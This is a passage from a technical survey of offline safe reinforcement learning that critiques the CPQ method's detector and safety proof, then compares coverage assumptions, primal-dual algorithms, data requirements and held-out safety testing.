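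Xu and colleagues reject this version because the policy also proposes in-distribution actions, and raising their estimated cost would damage performance. The change in an action's estimated cost depends on how often the policy and the drivers each choose it. Suppose the drivers took A 10 per cent of the time and the policy takes it 90 per cent of the time. A's estimated cost would be pushed up with a weight of 0.9 and down with a weight of only 0.1, so it would rise even though the log contains many examples of A.

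A mirrored CQL penalises a policy for departing from the density of the data, whereas CPQ aims to penalise it only for leaving the data's support. A good detector would classify action A as in-distribution, so CPQ would not penalise A however often the policy chose it. CPQ's advantage over a mirrored CQL therefore depends entirely on the detector, which is the least justified part of the method.

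The documentation of CORL, a collection of offline reinforcement learning implementations, describes CQL's core idea as minimising the values of out-of-distribution state-action pairs, but CQL itself has no detector to identify those pairs. For continuous actions, the version in the d3rlpy library draws half of its actions uniformly from the whole action range and half from the policy, then penalises a soft maximum of their values. This strongly lowers the value of an action whose value is implausibly high, even if the policy has not yet discovered that action. CPQ has no equivalent for an action with an implausibly low cost, because it samples only from the policy.

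CPQ also needs more precise estimates than CQL, because its threshold test depends on their values and not just their order. The estimated cost of a flagged action must rise above l, while that of a safe logged action must stay below it, which is why CPQ tunes α towards an absolute cost level.

### Settings and implementations

Xu and colleagues describe d as the only setting that needs tuning. They fixed the rest for their experiments on simulated robots:

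| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.995 |
| Actions sampled per state, n | 10 |
| Weight β in the CVAE | 1.5 |
| Target cost for flagged actions, l_c | 1.5 × l |
| Learning rate of the critics | 0.001 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.00001 |
| Lines per batch | 256 |
| Policy network | 2 layers of 300 units |
| Critic networks | 2 layers of 400 units |
| Training steps | 500,000 |

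The policy's learning rate is a hundredth of the critics'. This probably matters because the penalty depends on which actions the policy proposes, and a slower policy gives the cost critic time to raise its estimate for a newly proposed action before the policy has moved far towards it. The backups also take their next-step values from copies of the critics, whose parameters move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current ones at each step.

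Xu and colleagues have published their code for CPQ, but later comparisons often use other implementations. OSRL, a software library that accompanies *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, includes one.

The rule for flagging actions is worth checking first when comparing implementations, because a programmer could avoid the search for d by flagging a fixed share of the policy's sampled actions, such as the quarter with the highest divergence in each batch. This resembles the 75th percentile in the paper, but Xu and colleagues take their percentile from the logged actions, so the number of flagged actions can vary. The detector can flag all ten samples if the policy strays far from the data, and may flag none if the policy keeps to the most typical actions.

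Penalising a fixed quarter of the policy's own samples would penalise the same number of actions whether the policy had strayed completely from the data or stayed within it. In the first case, three-quarters of the OOD actions would go unpenalised. In the second, the penalty would keep raising the cost of familiar actions. Two programs called CPQ could differ in this respect, and their scores would then measure different methods.

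### Converting an episode limit into a threshold

Since benchmarks set the episode limit κ and CPQ needs the discounted threshold l, an implementation has to convert one into the other. FSRL, a companion library to OSRL for methods that can collect new data, does so for an algorithm called CVPO with the formula

l = κ (1 − γᵀ) / ( (1 − γ) T )

where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. The formula follows from spreading the permitted cost evenly. Each step then costs κ/T, and the discounted sum of T such steps is κ/T times (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). The same conversion can supply the l that CPQ needs, and l_c then follows as 1.5 times the result.

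For κ = 10, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is l = 1.0, as in the first driving example. With γ = 0.995, as Xu and colleagues used, it is 1.99. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 200 steps, it is 4.33. The same episode limit can therefore give quite different thresholds, and a value of l from one paper is hard to interpret without γ and T. The limit of l = 30 that Xu and colleagues used for their safe data corresponds to an episode cost of about 151 over 1,000 steps.

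The assumption that cost accrues evenly over an episode suits the paper's tasks, where the cost is the torque that the robot applies at every step, but it suits collisions much less well. Suppose κ = 5, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, so that l is about 0.5. An action that is certain to cause an immediate collision has a cost of at least 1 and fails the test, although the episode limit allows five collisions. An action that leads to ten collisions, all 500 steps away, has a discounted cost of less than 0.07 and passes, although ten collisions is twice the limit.

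The critic's estimates are exact in both cases. The errors come from applying a threshold derived from a steady average to costs that arrive in bursts, and no choice of α or d can correct them.

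## What does CPQ's own safety proof establish?

Xu and colleagues support CPQ with a theorem about the policy it reaches after many rounds of training. Let V̂_c(s) be the cost critic's average estimate over the policy's actions in state s, and V̂_r(s) the same average for the reward critic. V_r*(s) is the true reward value of the best safe policy that the log supports. Their Theorem 2 claims that, in the limit and for every state s in the dataset,

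V̂_c(s) ≤ l

| V_r*(s) − V̂_r(s) | ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)³ · G(ε) √δ

The first inequality in CPQ's proof limits only the critic's estimate of cost, and the second is too loose to be informative at realistic error levels. They therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that the policy will satisfy the safety constraint and can come close to the reward of the best safe policy.

### The assumptions

In each round, δ bounds the reward critic's mean squared error on the logged data when it fits either the masked or the ordinary backup.

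An action is OOD if the drivers' probability of taking it is at most ε times the policy's probability of proposing it, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, an action that the policy proposes half the time is OOD if the drivers took it at most 5 per cent of the time.

The remaining quantity, g(ε), describes states. Among all the states that the learned policy visits, it is the lowest frequency with which the drivers visited any of them, with later visits discounted. The two combine in

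G(ε) = √( (1 − γ)/γ ) + √ε / g(ε)

The appendix adds a coverage assumption, which bounds the ratio of how often any sequence of policies reaches a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the log. Xu and colleagues note that this ratio may be infinite if a single deterministic policy produced the data.

None of these assumptions concerns the accuracy of the cost critic.

### From estimated cost to true cost

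The proof of the cost part takes one line. The policy maximises reward estimates that the mask has set to zero wherever the estimated cost exceeds l. A policy that maximises them perfectly takes only actions whose estimated cost is at most l, so the average estimated cost of its actions is also at most l.

The same argument would work for any cost critic. If a faulty critic returned 0 for every action, every action would pass and V̂_c(s) would be 0, as the theorem requires, even if the car crashed on every drive.

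The estimated cost is an upper bound on the true cost in an ideal case, where the critic is a table with one entry per state and action and the log holds unlimited data on all of them. Minimising the Bellman error alone would make every entry exact. The penalty can only raise entries, and the backup passes those increases on to earlier steps, as Xu and colleagues show in their Theorem 1. No estimate is then below the true cost, so if the estimated cost is at most l, the true cost is too.

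Finite data break this link even without a neural network. Suppose 100 different manoeuvres each have a one-in-ten chance of causing an immediate collision, and the log contains 20 attempts at each. With l = 0.05, a manoeuvre passes if at most one of its 20 attempts ended in a collision. About 39 of the 100 pass by luck, although each has a true cost of 0.1, twice the limit. The penalty does not prevent this, because the detector is meant to flag unfamiliar actions and each of these manoeuvres appears 20 times in the log.

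Neural networks add errors of their own, such as the underestimation that Gao and colleagues measured. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name biased cost estimates as a cause of violations. Both papers study methods that can collect new data.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics on a fixed dataset. It adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average estimate and compares the total with the cost limit. This raises the estimate for any action on which the critics disagree, including logged actions that CPQ's detector would not flag.

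### When no action passes

The one-line proof also needs at least one passing action in every state. If all the estimates in a state are above l, so is their average, and the first inequality is false there.

Some states have no safe action, such as when a car is already going too fast to stop before a wall. But the problem can also arise where a safe policy exists, because the mask tests the cost of taking an action and then following the *current* policy.

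Suppose a car circles a track that the model treats as a single state. A fast step earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while a slow step earns 0.5 at no cost. The dataset contains many steps of both kinds, the critics are exact, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the cost limit l is 5. Under a policy that always drives slowly, a single fast step has a long-run cost of 1, which is within the limit, so the policy switches to fast driving for the higher reward. Once the policy always drives fast, a fast step has a long-run cost of 10, and a slow step followed by fast driving has a long-run cost of 9. Both exceed the limit, so both have a masked value of zero. The policy update therefore doesn't favour slowing down, and the long-run cost stays at 10, twice the limit.

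Smaller updates avoid this outcome. If the policy drives fast with probability p, its expected cost is 10p. Fast steps pass while p is at most 4/9, and slow steps pass while p is at most 5/9, so a policy that starts cautiously and changes gradually will hover around p = 4/9, where its expected cost is about 4.4. Xu and colleagues gave the policy a low learning rate, which may help for this reason. However, their proof assumes that the policy switches to the best masked action in each round, and it takes a limit without showing that training converges.

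Other methods have a separate rule for states where no action is safe. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a safety threshold to each state and divides the states into a safe region, where the policy may trade safety for performance, and an unsafe region, where safety comes first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) trains a recovery policy and argues that, where the data contain no safe action, an unknown action that might be safe is better than one known to be dangerous. CPQ gives both kinds of action the same masked value of zero.

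### Policies that cannot rule an action out

Another gap arises because Xu and colleagues use a Gaussian policy, which gives some probability to every action in its range, including actions that fail the test.

For example, suppose the reward estimate for an acceleration a is 10a, and the mask removes every a above 1. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.1, the masked objective is highest when the mean is about 0.83. About 4.5 per cent of the policy's actions then exceed 1. If those actions have an average estimated cost of 100 and the rest average 8, the policy's average estimated cost is about 12, which exceeds a limit of l = 10.

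A narrower distribution would put less probability on those actions. A developer could also run only the policy's mean action, but the cost critic's estimates are for the policy that samples its actions, so they would not describe the policy in use.

### A limit in every state

The CMDP limits only the expected cost from the start of an episode. Theorem 2 limits the expected cost from every state in the dataset onwards, and the mask applies this limit to each action separately. If the estimates are exact and the dataset includes the starting states, meeting the every-state limit is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the CMDP's limit.

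Suppose one drive in ten runs into roadworks, where even the best driving has an expected cost of 5, and the rest of the route has no cost. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost from the start is 0.5, within a limit of l = 1. But at the roadworks every action has an expected cost of at least 5 and so fails CPQ's check against the limit, which means CPQ cannot learn how to drive through.

The test on individual actions also rules out useful mixtures of actions. On the earlier route with the blind junction, the best policy under the CMDP speeds at the junction a quarter of the time and earns 32.5 overall. The mask excludes speeding there because the cost of speeding, 4, exceeds the limit of 1, so the most CPQ can earn is 30. The theorem's V_r* is this lower figure, since the proof requires every action of the best safe policy to pass the mask.

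The stricter limit is useful because an average over all drives hides the full risk faced by a driver who has reached the roadworks. But a developer who only needs to meet the CMDP's limit gives up reward for protection the task does not require. The every-state limit also ignores cost already incurred, so it does not track how much of an episode's budget remains.

### How the reward proof works

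The reward part resembles an earlier analysis by Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. Their algorithm uses the same kind of masked backup, but its filter removes combinations of state and action that are rare in the data, with no cost involved. The proof by Xu and colleagues has four steps:

1. The gap in reward value equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average over the states that the learned policy visits. In each state, the quantity averaged is how much more the best safe policy's action is worth than the learned policy's action.
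2. The best safe policy's actions pass the mask, and the learned policy picks the highest masked estimate. The difference in each state is therefore at most the critic's error on one action plus its error on the other.
3. The critic's error after a round of backups is at most the new errors from that round plus γ times the previous error at the next state. These errors add up over the rounds.
4. The bound δ applies to averages over the log, but step 1 needs averages over what the learned policy does. The proof takes passing the mask to mean that an action is in-distribution. This limits how far the policy's visits can differ from the drivers', and g(ε) enters here.

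Step 1 concerns the learned policy's true reward, although the theorem refers to the critic's estimate. So if the remaining steps held, the reward part would describe real performance, unlike the cost part.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on the mask classifying every action correctly, but it can remove some of the best safe policy's actions and keep some OOD actions.

Step 3 has a more serious problem. Besides the fitting error, it produces a second term, which measures how far the best safe policy's values are from satisfying the *learned* policy's backup. Written out, this term is

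γ E[ Q_r*(s′, a*) − Q_r*(s′, a′) ]

where Q_r* is the reward value under the best safe policy, a* is that policy's next action and a′ is the learned policy's. The term is small only if the learned policy already chooses well.

Liu and colleagues keep a comparable term in the bound for one of their algorithms. They say it is not guaranteed to be small in general, although it was often negligible in their examples. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues replace the term's mean square with δ, citing their assumption about fitting errors. But a critic can fit its backups perfectly even when the policy chooses bad actions. With γ = 0.99, if the learned policy's next action is always worth 1 less than the best safe one, the squared term is 0.98 however well the critic fits. Bounding it by δ assumes that the policy is already nearly as good as the best safe policy on the logged data, which is most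 of what the theorem is meant to prove.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Even if every step were sound, the bound would be very loose. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and 100, so the values of any two policies differ by at most 100. The theorem adds information only if its bound is below 100.

The factor 4γ/(1 − γ)³ is 3.96 million. If the second term of G is zero, G is about 0.1, and the bound is about 398,000 times √δ. This is below 100 only if δ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which means the critic's typical error would have to be less than 0.00025 on values of up to 100. To guarantee a gap of at most 10, δ would have to be 100 times smaller.

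The requirement depends heavily on the discount factor and on the second term of G:

| γ | Second term of G | Largest possible gap | The bound is informative if δ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.995 | 0 | 200 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Xu and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments. The last row is for ε = 0.01 and g(ε) = 0.001. This is the best possible g(ε) for a policy that visits 1,000 states, because at least one of those states must account for no more than a thousandth of the drivers' visits.

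The robots in CPQ's experiments have continuous states, so the probability of any exact state is normally zero and the bound is infinite. Treating g(ε) as a probability density avoids the zero, but the density may still be tiny somewhere along the policy's path, which would make the bound very large.

The proof needs g(ε) because CPQ's detector checks whether an action is usual for its state, but not whether the state itself is usual. Liu and colleagues filter on the frequency of the state and action together, which lets them replace g(ε) with a threshold that the developer sets. To test how much rare states matter, they trained BCQ, which filters only on actions, on a simulated one-legged robot. It first learned a good policy, then lost it as training continued. This did not happen when they added a filter that ignored values from the rarest 2 per cent of states.

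### Can tuning the detector tighten the bound?

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer can make G(ε) as small as possible by adjusting d, the detector's threshold. However, the first term of G does not depend on ε, and that term alone produced the requirement of 6 × 10⁻⁸. The paper also gives no formula linking d to ε. Because d applies to the divergence of an action's code, while ε is a ratio between two probabilities, a developer cannot tell which ε corresponds to a given d.

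The formula for G also appears to contain a slip. The appendix states a bound on the coverage ratio in which ε multiplies the term containing g(ε), but the derivation below it ends with 1 − ε instead. The final result uses ε.

The two versions imply opposite choices of ε. In the proof, the policy may take an action only if the drivers' probability of taking it is at least ε times the policy's own. When ε is close to 0, the policy may take actions that the drivers rarely took. When ε = 1, it must copy the drivers' probabilities exactly. The log covers such a policy best, so the extra term should vanish there, as it does in the version with 1 − ε. In the published formula, the bound is instead tightest when ε is close to 0 and the filter is most permissive.

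With the correction, the second term of G becomes √(1 − ε)/g(ε). For ε = 0.01 and g(ε) = 0.001, it rises from 100 to 995. The term is now small only if ε is close to 1, which would bring back the density matching that CPQ was designed to avoid. On mixed data, there may then be no safe policy for the theorem to compare CPQ with.

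## What can be guaranteed from a fixed dataset?

CPQ's Theorem 2 bounds the cost critic's estimates but not the policy's true cost. Other offline methods have proofs about the true cost. These usually show that, for a log of n lines, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's discounted reward is within about ε of the best safe policy's, and its discounted cost either meets the limit l or exceeds it by at most about ε. Unlike in Theorem 2, ε is an error in reward or cost, and δ is the probability that the log is misleading. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the log contains enough evidence about the policies being compared, a condition called coverage.

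### How theorists measure coverage

For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the share of its visits that fall on state s and action a, with later visits discounted. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the log's lines that contain the same pair. Coverage depends on the ratio d/μ. Suppose the drivers swerved in 10 per cent of the lines for some situation, and a policy reaches that situation equally often but always swerves. The ratio is then 10. Only about 100 in every 1,000 lines for that situation show the result of the policy's action, so the learner needs roughly ten times as much data as it would if the policy had produced the log.

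The ratio can grow quickly along a route. Suppose a policy takes the correct turn at ten junctions in a row, and the drivers took each correct turn half the time. Only one drive in 1,024 follows the whole route, so the ratio at the end is 1,024, even though no single turn is unusual.

Some proofs require a bound on the largest ratio, C∞. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) instead requires a bound on C₂, the root mean square of the ratio over the log, which is a weaker requirement. If a policy swerves once in 100 steps and the drivers swerved once in 10,000, the largest ratio is 100, but the root mean square is only about 1.4 because so few lines of the log have the high ratio.

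All-policy coverage puts one bound on the ratios of every policy the learner might consider, while single-policy coverage requires a bound, C*, only for one optimal safe policy. If the candidates include a policy that drives through red lights, all-policy coverage requires a log in which drivers did so reasonably often, which means someone has already taken the risks that offline learning is supposed to avoid. A log from good drivers can satisfy single-policy coverage without containing any examples of running red lights.

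### An action that the log never shows

For example, a car might have two options, braking and swerving. Braking gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. Swerving gives a reward of 2, but it leads to a clear road in one possible world and to a ditch, with a cost of 10, in another. The cost limit is l = 1, and every driver in the log braked.

The log is the same in both worlds, so any algorithm must swerve with the same probability p in both. In the world with the ditch, the expected cost is 10p, so a safe algorithm needs p ≤ 0.1. Its expected reward in the other world is then at most 1.1, when it could safely have earned 2. Adding a million more lines of braking to the log would not help, nor would knowing the cost function in advance, as some of the theorems assume, because where the swerve leads would still be unknown.

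CPQ resolves this ambiguity by assuming that swerving leads to the ditch. Theorems that assume single-policy coverage do not apply, because the log contains no swerves and the best safe policy swerves in both worlds, always in one and a tenth of the time in the other. The log supports a comparison only with policies that always brake.

A dataset with good coverage can still miss a useful action. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) gives a two-action example in which the log follows exactly the same distribution as the best policy, so C* = 1. That policy takes one of the actions with a small probability p. A log of n lines misses that action with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least one half if p ≤ 1 − 2^(−1/n). For 1,000 lines, this condition holds for any p below about 0.07 per cent.

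Their theorem still holds because such a rare action contributes little to an average. They show that reweighted log lines approximate the best policy's average behaviour with an error that shrinks in proportion to C*/√n. The result requires the cost of a single step to be bounded, and the error grows with that bound. If one kind of crash costs 1,000 and everything else costs at most 1, the bound is 1,000.

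As written, the assumption limits the ratio only for pairs that have positive probability in the log. It would therefore allow the best policy to take actions the drivers never took, and the example with the ditch would contradict the theorem. The proof requires the best policy to stay within the log's support.

### Why coverage is not enough on its own

Coverage and enough data make accurate estimates possible when the states fit in a small table. Larger problems need a network or another restricted set of functions, and the proofs then need a further assumption about that set. One such assumption, realisability, is that the set contains the true critic of every candidate policy. A stronger one, completeness, is that applying a Bellman backup to any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set.

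Adding functions to a set can break completeness, because the Bellman backup of a new function may lie outside the enlarged set. A larger network is therefore not necessarily more likely to satisfy this assumption.

Hong and colleagues cite an impossibility result by Foster and co-authors, which confirmed a conjecture by Chen and Jiang. It shows that coverage and realisability of the critics are not enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Every positive result for large state spaces therefore needs a further assumption.

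### Guarantees that need every policy covered

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, gave the first approach to this problem with several constraints at once. For one constraint, each round of their method has four steps:

1. Learn a policy for reward minus λ times cost, using fitted Q-iteration, which treats each round of backups as a regression on the log.
2. Estimate that policy's reward and cost separately, using a similar regression in which the next action comes from the policy.
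3. Adjust λ according to the estimated violation, up to a cap B.
4. Stop if the average policy and average multiplier are within ω of an equilibrium.

The method returns a mixture of the learned policies, picking one at random before each drive and following it to the end. Even with exact estimates, stopping at a gap of ω allows the mixture to exceed the limit by up to (ω + D)/B, where D is the extra reward that the learned policy earns by breaking the limit and B is the cap. A higher cap makes violations less rewarding.

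The proof requires completeness and a form of all-policy coverage that includes policies that switch between candidates at every step. According to Hong and colleagues, the number of lines of data required grows as C∞/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε²) times a measure of how rich the set of functions is. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰ is 10²⁰.

Instead of completeness, Hong and colleagues assume realisability and a second set of functions that includes the best policy's coverage ratio. Their primal-dual-critic algorithm (PDCA) chooses the policy first, then sets the multiplier in response. With one constraint, it sets the multiplier to its cap B if the estimated cost is over the limit and to zero otherwise. The policy update must perform well against any such sequence of multipliers. PDCA also returns a mixture of policies.

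Its cost critic minimises

2 × (Bellman error) − E[ Q_c(s, a′) − Q_c(s, a) ]

with a′ from the policy and a from the log. The second term raises the estimated cost of the policy's actions relative to the logged ones. This is the mirrored form of CQL that Xu and colleagues rejected for CPQ because it also penalises familiar actions. In PDCA, the Bellman term limits the distortion, because it measures the error under the least favourable reweighting of the log that the second set of functions allows.

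The number of lines of data needed grows as C₂²/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²), where φ measures how far below the cost limit some policy can stay. At γ = 0.99, the improved power of 1 − γ alone reduces this number by a factor of 10¹². The cost limit holds up to an error of order ε.

PDCA needs all-policy coverage for only one step, choosing the multiplier. This step requires an accurate cost estimate for every policy the algorithm tries, and bias in those estimates distorts the choice, as it does in practical Lagrangian methods. Hong and colleagues suggest that relying only on single-policy coverage would probably require pessimistic cost estimates, which CPQ also uses.

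### Guarantees that need only one good policy covered

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, had already found another way to do this for finite tables of states and actions. Their method, DPDL, directly optimises how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are linear in these visits, and further equations keep the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. DPDL also caps the policy's visits to each pair at ψ times the pair's frequency in the log.

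This cap largely excludes rare state-action pairs, whatever their estimated cost, so the policy almost never visits a pair absent from the log. Because the cap covers states and actions together, it also keeps the policy away from unfamiliar states, which CPQ's action detector does not check.

If ψ is at least C*, DPDL meets the cost limit exactly with high probability and needs a number of lines that grows as

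N C*/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²)

N is the number of states plus the number of constraints, or the number of state-action pairs if that is smaller. The number of constraints matters because the best safe policy may have to mix actions, as at the blind junction, and learning it then requires data on one extra state-action pair. DPDL averages the visits and returns a single policy, whereas a mixture of policies can meet the limit on average even if some of them exceed it.

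Nobody knows C* in advance. If ψ is too small, the policy may lose reward and exceed the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore give an adaptive version that starts with a small ψ and doubles it after each run. It stops once successive solutions have consistent visits and safe policies, and the reward has nearly stopped improving. With high probability, the final ψ is at most 4C*.

Hong and Tewari extend single-policy coverage to very large state spaces by assuming a linear MDP. Each state-action pair has d known features, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in those features. The true critics are then linear too, which gives realisability and completeness without further assumptions. Their algorithm considers only feature averages that it can form by weighting the logged lines, with no weight above C*. The result again holds up to ε, but the algorithm needs C* as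 an input.

Pessimistic dual value iteration (2021), by Runzhe Wu and three co-authors, combines an adjustable penalty on cost with value estimates that include an allowance for uncertainty. Its bounds on lost reward and constraint violation depend on the size of that allowance, so poor data coverage weakens the bounds rather than violating an assumption. Hong and Tewari note that it permits more general constraints and focuses on fixed-length episodes, with transition probabilities that mix known models in unknown proportions.

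### What a strictly safe policy makes possible

Most of these proofs assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. In the notation above, that policy's discounted cost must be at most l − φ/(1 − γ) for some φ > 0. The learner usually needs φ as an input but does not need the policy.

The condition limits how high the price on cost must go. Write λ* for the multiplier at the optimum and R* for the best safe policy's reward. At that price no policy has a combined value above R*, including the strictly safe one, so

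λ* ≤ (R* − reward of the strictly safe policy) / (l − its cost)

At the blind junction, the best policy earns 32.5 with a cost of 1, and always slowing down earns 30 with no cost. The formula gives λ* ≤ 2.5, and λ* is exactly 2.5. At λ = 2.5, the penalty for speeding's cost of 4 is 2.5 × 4 = 10, which equals the extra reward for speeding.

A lower cap fails because it can leave the multiplier too small to deter speeding. If the multiplier cannot exceed 2, speeding still gains at least 10 − 8 = 2, so the best response is always to speed, with a cost of four times the limit. Chemingui and colleagues argue that restricting the multiplier does not change the solution, since if some positive multiplier solves the problem, so does a multiplier of 1. The junction example contradicts this, because speeding gains 6 when the multiplier is 1. The right policy still meets one of the optimality conditions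 at that multiplier, but it no longer has the highest combined value. This may partly explain why O3SRL exceeded the limit on a drone task when its cap was low.

As with O3SRL, an approximate equilibrium with error ξ exceeds the cost limit by at most ξ/(B − λ*), provided the cap B is above λ*. The learner can then aim for a slightly lower limit to keep the cost within the original one.

For example, if γ = 0.99, l = 1 and some policy has zero cost, then φ = 0.01, and λ* is at most 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The version of PDCA with an exact limit sets B = 5/φ = 500, lowers the limit by φε = 0.01ε and reaches an equilibrium error of at most 2ε. The optimal multiplier for the lower limit is at most slightly over 100, so the returned policy's cost exceeds that limit by at most about 0.005ε. This is less than the 0.01ε margin, so the policy meets the original limit. Its reward falls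 short by at most 2ε from the equilibrium error and 5ε from the tighter limit.

The proof needs one more kind of coverage. Hong and colleagues assume that their second set of functions also contains the ratio of an optimal policy for a stricter limit, and Hong and Tewari require the log to cover two policies. "Exact" in these theorems still refers to expected cost and allows a failure probability of δ.

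### When no policy has room to spare

Chen and colleagues prove that zero violation is impossible in general without Slater's condition. For any algorithm and any log of size n, they construct a problem with a single constraint and good coverage in which the expected violation is at least on the order of 1/√n. If every safe policy sits exactly on the limit, the learner has no margin for estimation error.

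Hong and colleagues call the condition mild because a developer can satisfy it by loosening the limit slightly. PDCA also works without the condition, but the number of lines it needs then grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², and the limit holds only approximately. For a limit on average energy use, that may be a small concession.

If the rule is no collisions at all, Slater's condition always fails, because costs are never negative and so no policy can have a cost below l = 0. Loosening the limit means accepting some collisions. The lower bound by Chen and colleagues uses signals that can be positive or negative, so it doesn't directly settle this case, but a simple calculation does. If a manoeuvre causes a collision once in 1,000 attempts, a log of 1,000 attempts will contain no collisions about 37 per cent of the time, and will then look just like a log of a harmless manoeuvre. Certifying zero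 cost therefore requires knowledge from outside the log, such as a physical model.

### How much data the bounds require

The theorems use different scales for reward. Hong and Tewari measure reward per step, so their published bound contains only (1 − γ)². Converted to discounted totals, it contains (1 − γ)⁴, as do the bounds of Hong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

| Result | What the log must cover | Main further assumptions | Growth in lines needed | Cost limit |
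|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Every policy, and switches between policies | Completeness | C∞/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε²) | Up to an error |
| Hong and colleagues | Every policy | Realisability, known φ | C₂²/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) | Up to about ε, or exact with a tighter limit |
| Chen and colleagues | One optimal policy | Finite table, known φ | N C*/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) | Exact |
| Hong and Tewari | One optimal policy, or two for an exact limit | Linear features, known φ and C* | C*²d³/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) | Up to ε, or exact with a tighter limit |

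The formulas omit logarithms and constants, so they show how the data requirement scales but not how many drives a developer needs to record. Still, for DPDL with N = 100, C* = 10, γ = 0.99, φ = 0.01 and a permitted loss of ε = 5, the formula gives 4 × 10¹³ lines. The MetaDrive dataset described earlier has at most a million, and driving involves far more than 100 states.

Chen and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least N C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) lines in the worst case, which is 4 × 10⁷ here. In their hard problems, the best policy has to spread its choices over many rarely logged actions, each of which may be slightly good or slightly bad, so the learner needs evidence on all of them. Chen and colleagues describe DPDL as optimal up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this example, but this treats φ as a constant. The gap also includes a factor of 1/φ², which is 10,000 here. This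 factor is largest for strict limits, because φ cannot exceed (1 − γ)l when costs are non-negative.

These figures also assume independent lines, but consecutive lines of a drive are strongly related. For a log of one long trajectory, Chen and colleagues obtain a bound that is larger by a factor of the mixing time squared. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps before the state no longer depends on where the car started. A mixing time of 100 steps multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

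### Which assumptions can a developer check?

A developer can check some of this from the log. How the drivers recorded the lines determines whether they are independent. If one group of drivers stayed well below the limit, their average cost is evidence for Slater's condition that requires no extrapolation. In a small tabular problem, the developer can also compute a given policy's coverage if they can estimate the transition probabilities well enough from the log.

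The developer cannot check some other assumptions. C* depends on the best safe policy, which is what the learner is trying to find, although the adaptive version of DPDL partly avoids this problem. Checking realisability would require comparing the network with the true critics, which are unknown. When states are continuous, the developer also has to estimate densities or rely on features to measure coverage.

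Le and colleagues' method runs in practice, but only with discrete actions. They tested it on a navigation task and a simulated racing car with limits on lane keeping and smoothness. DPDL and Hong and Tewari's linear algorithm are fully specified, but neither paper reports an experiment in its main text.

The neural-network version of PDCA replaces the exact optimisations with gradient steps and treats the bound on the coverage ratio as a setting to tune. Hong and colleagues tested it on five simulated robot tasks and measured an average normalised cost of 0.93 on one and between 2.29 and 3.53 on the other four. CPQ, which they list among the methods without provable guarantees, exceeded the limit on only one task (1.27), although it earned almost no reward on two of the others. The neural version of PDCA does not meet the conditions of the PDCA theorem, so these results don't refute it,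 but a proof for the idealised algorithm is evidently a poor guide to how safe its practical version will be.

### Promising only to improve on the drivers

A weaker guarantee, that the method will do at least as well as the drivers, requires much less coverage in the log. The drivers' behaviour policy produced the data, so its coverage ratio is 1 for every state-action pair, and the method always has a well-covered policy to compare with.

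Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) applies this idea to finite tables of states and actions. Where the log contains too few examples of an action in a given state, the new policy keeps the drivers' probability for that action. It can improve on the drivers only among the well-documented actions. Multi-objective SPIBB extends the comparison to several signals, so that with high probability the new policy is no worse than the drivers on reward or on cost, up to a stated margin. In the ditch example, the drivers never swerved, so the new policy would never swerve either.

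WSAC (weighted safe actor-critic, 2024) has a similar aim, allows general function approximation and has a practical version. Its critics are trained to fit the logged data while making the learned policy compare badly with a chosen reference policy, and the learned policy is trained to do well even under those estimates. The learned policy is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the reference and to be as safe, up to an error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the size of the dataset.

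A guarantee that the learned policy is no worse than a reference policy is only as good as the reference. The mixed drivers on the route with the blind junction had an average cost of 2, so a policy that is no worse than theirs may still have twice the allowed cost of 1. The guarantee is much more useful if the developer can identify the cautious drivers and use them as the reference, provided the log covers their driving well.

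### Testing the finished policy on held-out data

Seldonian methods get their guarantee from a final test rather than from the learning algorithm. They use one part of the log to find a candidate policy and another part to test whether it meets the limit with confidence 1 − δ. If the policy does not pass, the method returns no solution. The probability of releasing an unsafe policy is therefore at most δ, whether or not the critics were accurate.

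Suppose the held-out part contains 1,000 independent drives that followed the candidate policy, and each drive's cost is at most 50. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the true average cost is at most 1.94 above the measured average with 95 per cent confidence. If the episode limit is κ = 10, the policy passes when its measured average is at most 8.06. This calculation requires neither realisability nor a strictly safe policy.

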